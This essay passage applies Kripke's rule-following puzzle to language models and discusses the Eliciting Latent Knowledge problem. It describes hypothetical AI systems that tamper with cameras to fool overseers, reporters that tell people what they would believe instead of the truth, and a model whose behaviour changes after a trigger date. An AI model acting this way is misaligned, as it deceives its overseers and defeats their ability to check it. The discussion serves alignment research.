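Kripke's puzzle is about whether any fact determines what a speaker means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that his sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. If the speaker still cannot find a fact that makes "plus" mean plus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. Calling a hedgehog a monotreme in 2031 is a mistake if the model has the concept MONOTREME and correct if it has QUONOTREME. If no fact determines which concept the model has, the label is neither correct nor incorrect, so the model has nothing to be warranted in claiming.

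### Dispositions

One reply is that the speaker meant plus because they were disposed to give the sum, and would have answered 125 if asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out Kripke's objections. A person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. They therefore also fit "skaddition", which gives the sum when the numbers are small enough that the person has some disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise. Asking what the person would say with a much bigger brain and a much longer life doesn't help, because nobody knows, and they might go mad. If we add that they would carry out their intention for the word "plus", we assume what the sceptic asked us to show.

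The objection applies even more clearly to a language model. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and its weights determine how likely each output is for each input. Even a complete list of these probabilities could fit both addition and skaddition.

Dispositions also include mistakes. Suppose a speaker regularly gives 10 for 6 + 5, 11 for 6 + 6 and 12 for 6 + 7. If dispositions determine meaning, this speaker is correctly applying another function rather than adding badly. By the same reasoning, a model that calls hedgehogs monotremes is correctly applying a concept that covers both, which is the disjunction problem again.

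Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They report that models trained on addition were nearly always right for numbers of lengths seen in training, but that accuracy collapsed for longer ones. They also examined six published methods for handling longer numbers. Many extended the range, but none removed the collapse. They argue that a system that had learned the rule should get gradually worse as its memory runs out, not fail suddenly.

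The collapse is good evidence that these models do not add as a careful person with a pencil does, but it doesn't show that they had learned a different function. Someone who tries to add two 40-digit numbers in their head will usually get it wrong too, and we call that a failed attempt at addition. To say the same of a model, we would need to know what it was attempting, and we cannot learn that from its dispositions alone.

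Barman and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can form a general rule and apply it. One of their tests uses 214 school word problems, each paired with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and numbers. The model has to write a general function for the problem and apply it to the variant's numbers. Passing this test is better evidence than a correct answer alone, but it does not answer Kripke's sceptic. If a speaker explains that "plus" means putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, the sceptic can reply that by "count" they have always meant "quount". The sceptic can make the same kind of reply about a plus sign in the model's function.

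### Simplicity and natural kinds

Kripke rejected the idea that people mean the simplest function that fits what they do, which would seem to favour plus over quus. He argued that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but cannot tell us what fact they are about. Simplicity also depends on which words one learns first. Suppose "bleen" is like "grue" with the colours exchanged. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", and might find it needlessly complicated. For a neural network, what counts as simple depends on its design and training, and may not match what people find simple.

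Goodman's solution was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions. A model trained on human writing would pick up the same habits of prediction. But chemists once relied heavily on PHLOGISTON, so entrenchment doesn't ensure that a concept fits the world.

In the 1980s, the American philosopher David Lewis appealed to the world instead of to the judge's habits. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them really are alike. When several candidates fit a person's use of a concept equally well, the concept is about the most natural one, other things being equal. This view suits a realist, because a kind can be natural whether or not anyone has discovered it. The view excludes QUONOTREME, since the year in which someone first examines an animal has nothing to do with what the animal is like. It also fits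 the proposal that training gives a model's internal states their functions, since the year doesn't help explain why well-informed raters rewarded the model's answers.

Naturalness helps less when the candidates are all fairly natural. Egg-laying mammals are alike in an important way, and so are mammals that share an ancestor, so it is unclear which group a pupil's concept picks out. A determined sceptic will also ask why our concepts should favour natural properties at all. Lewis thought this preference is part of what makes a thought have one content rather than another, so he had no deeper fact to offer. His reply is still the best one for a realist, because it makes the correctness of a judgement depend on the animals and not on anyone's agreement.

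### Agreement with other people

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, stops looking for a fact about what a speaker means and asks instead when people may say that someone means plus. In one of his examples, a customer gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. People who see enough exchanges like this may say that both mean five by "five". If a child keeps answering 5 to sums like 68 + 57, others will correct her, and may eventually stop saying that she means plus.

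This solution is hard to reconcile with realism because, like a consensus theory of truth, it implies that a whole community could not be wrong about hedgehogs. It also implies that nothing could settle whether MONOTREME applies to the swamp animal, since nobody will ever be inclined to classify that animal either way.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community faces the same problem as an individual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument that a community's dispositions are also finite, so everything its members agree on also fits skaddition. Kripke had argued that a person who has always lived alone cannot be mistaken about a rule, because whatever seems right to them is right. Blackburn pointed out that one could say the same of a community, since nobody outside it can correct it.

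### Following a rule without interpreting it

McDowell thinks that the sceptic misunderstands what it is to grasp a rule. Wittgenstein wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows in what people do. If grasping a rule always meant interpreting it, each interpretation would need another, without end. Walkers who come to a signpost don't usually consider whether it might point backwards. They have learned the custom of following signposts, and as McDowell puts it, "I simply act as I have been trained to."

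A neural network also acts as its training has shaped it to, so McDowell needs a further condition, that the training introduce the learner to a custom in which actions can be right or wrong. According to Barman and colleagues, a speaker is subject to an ongoing practice of correction, while a model under test is judged only against a benchmark, a fixed record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. They add that such a practice can determine which continuation is correct without showing what ability produces it.

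McDowell seems right that someone can mean plus without having an inner instruction that excludes quus. But his reply does not help with the question of evidence. Two pupils may have had the same lessons and both answer without interpreting anything, yet one may still answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57.

### What the weights can show

Researchers can inspect every weight in a network, but Kripke's sceptical argument about which function it computes still applies, because the sceptic already grants us every fact about the mechanism. Kripke rejects the reply that a speaker is like a machine whose workings embody addition, since a real machine is finite and can break down. If a calculator with a worn part prints 5, nothing in the part determines whether the machine is adding incorrectly or computing quus correctly. We could appeal to what the designers intended, but the sceptic could then ask what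 they meant by "plus". If a network learned its rule from data, its designers may not have had a particular rule in mind.

Access to the weights helps with the question of evidence. Suppose a model classifying quonotremes reads the date in its prompt and, if the date is 2030 or later, looks for hedgehogs. Tests using only current dates would not reveal this, but a researcher might find the part of the model that responds to dates, alter it and see the labels change. Inspection might also show that a network adds numbers column by column instead of relying on memorised sums.

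A component that responded to every monotreme the model had read about might stand for MONOTREME or for EGG-LAYING MAMMAL. A researcher could test it on text about a fossil mammal that laid eggs but was not a monotreme. The result could rule out one of these interpretations, but after any number of such tests, others would still fit all the results.

### When the checkers cannot tell either

A curator who tests a model on fossils has to know which fossils are monotremes. If the model can detect something that no zoologist can, she has no correct answer to compare with its label. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's defences. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted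 video people would like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

To predict that video correctly, the system must presumably represent the tampering somewhere inside it. People would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there. They could add a component, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions about cases simple enough for them to know what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

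- A direct translator puts the system's own representation of events into human terms. If the system tracks what is at each position (x, y, z), for example, the translator looks through these positions for the diamond and reports where it is.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and reports that.

If people label every training case correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answers in all of them, so any score based on those answers is the same for both. Their answers differ only where people would be fooled, and people cannot supply correct labels for those cases. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

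The structure is the same as with plus and quus, except that the two rules diverge at the limit of what people can judge. But the human simulator is not artificial like quus. What people would believe is an ordinary thing for a model to represent, especially one trained on human writing, so an appeal to naturalness will not rule out the simulator.

More cameras would help people judge more cases. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that defeat any set of sensors. They also think it dangerous to depend on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

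### Asking for what is actually a tree

The online post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that telling a model to report what is actually so would not solve the problem. People use some procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good fake can pass it. Learning this procedure, including its faults, helps a model predict what people will say much more than learning what is actually a tree does. Defining an actual tree as whatever people would call a tree after studying it for as long as they liked has its own problem, because they might never reach a conclusion or might reach a wrong one.

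The model also learned the word "actually" from people, who apply it to fakes that have fooled them. Asking for what is actually a tree therefore leaves open how the model interprets "actually", just as explaining "plus" by counting left open what "count" meant. Even understanding the request might not be enough to identify a tree. The post describes a person in a room with a computer that predicts a camera's pictures by simulating every molecule in the scene. The person knows what we mean by a tree but still has to find one among the molecules.

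A commenter suggested that a model could learn how words connect to things if a person rewarded it during real tasks, such as cutting down a tree. The reply was that the person giving the reward can be fooled too, for example by a papier-mâché tree.

This argument is strongest when the model has to predict what people say. The post allows that a model might need the concept of an actual tree, or something close to it, for its other predictions. MONOTREME gives some reason for hope, because a model that had to predict the DNA of newly sequenced animals would do better by tracking their real lines of descent than by tracking what museum visitors call them. According to the post, there is less reason for hope with very capable models, because their concepts will probably differ more from ours.

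### Attempts to solve the problem

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an early proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example by responding more to changes in the predictor's internal state. It explains that a human simulator could get this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among events that a person would think consistent with the video. Its answers would vary as required without reporting what the system had represented.

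Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They count an answer y to a question about Y as honest if the system considers no other value more probable:

Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the system observes), for every value y′.

Suppose training rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess and does not otherwise favor one fully capable system over another. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, this training can provably produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest system. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system that this training produces will be a simulator.

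The title is stronger than the theorem about a perfect evaluator, which shows that training with such an evaluator cannot guarantee honesty, not that honesty is unlikely. The theorem also covers only feedback on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future methods might use feedback from a network's internal states, though they offer no solution themselves. They also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which excludes the case where the system has no concept that corresponds to ours.

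One way to read a model's internal states is to train a second model to answer questions about them, as Karvonen and others did in 2025 with "activation oracles". People can check an oracle's answers only where they have another way of knowing what the states represent. In other cases, the oracle might be giving the answers people expect to hear.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that states facts in one form and reports what people say in another. A user could then ask for the fact rather than for what a human would say. Training would also penalise stated reasons that do not support their conclusions. The proposal addresses the human simulator directly, though the system would still have to learn what the factual form means when people are wrong. The paper concedes that the system might be unable to express some of its internal beliefs. These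 could include those people most need to hear about, since people may lack words for what they cannot detect.

### Whether people do any better

People also learn their concepts from finitely many examples. Passing exams doesn't show whether a pupil has the concept MONOTREME or QUONOTREME, or whether they write what they believe or what they expect the examiner to believe. If this underdetermination deprived learned systems of warrant, it would deprive people of it too. But people have some advantages, which affect the questions of fact and evidence differently.

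People can narrow the problem by acting to get evidence they did not have before. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, and in 1846 Johann Galle looked through a telescope and found Neptune about one degree from its calculated position. Someone who suspects that a tree is papier-mâché can saw into it. But acting excludes only those rivals that make a difference to the result of something people can do now. No action in 2026 can show whether a pupil has the concept MONOTREME or QUONOTREME if the pupil's answers about present animals would be the same either way.

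Having several senses narrows the problem too, because few fake trees look, feel and smell like wood. But if someone's concept differs from TREE only in cases they have never encountered, their senses will agree in every case they have encountered. That agreement therefore gives no reason to think the concept is TREE.

Correction by other people does more. If a pupil calls a hedgehog a monotreme in 2031, others will tell her that she is wrong. An externalist about reference can add that they are right, because her word "monotreme" has always meant what it means in her community. This answers the sceptic's question about the pupil but raises the same question about the community, where Blackburn's objection applies and a realist needs something like Lewis's natural kinds. Correction also fails when a fake would fool everyone. A learned system can share the pupil's advantage to some extent,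 since its words can borrow their reference from the same community and people can keep correcting and retraining it after its first tests.

People also have the advantage of resembling one another. Children who have seen the same few sums usually continue in the same way. Kripke treats this agreement as a brute fact about human life, so it doesn't refute his sceptic. But it does support Mancoridis and colleagues' point about exams, that ten correct answers are weaker evidence about a network than about a child, even though the answers are compatible with just as many concepts in both cases.
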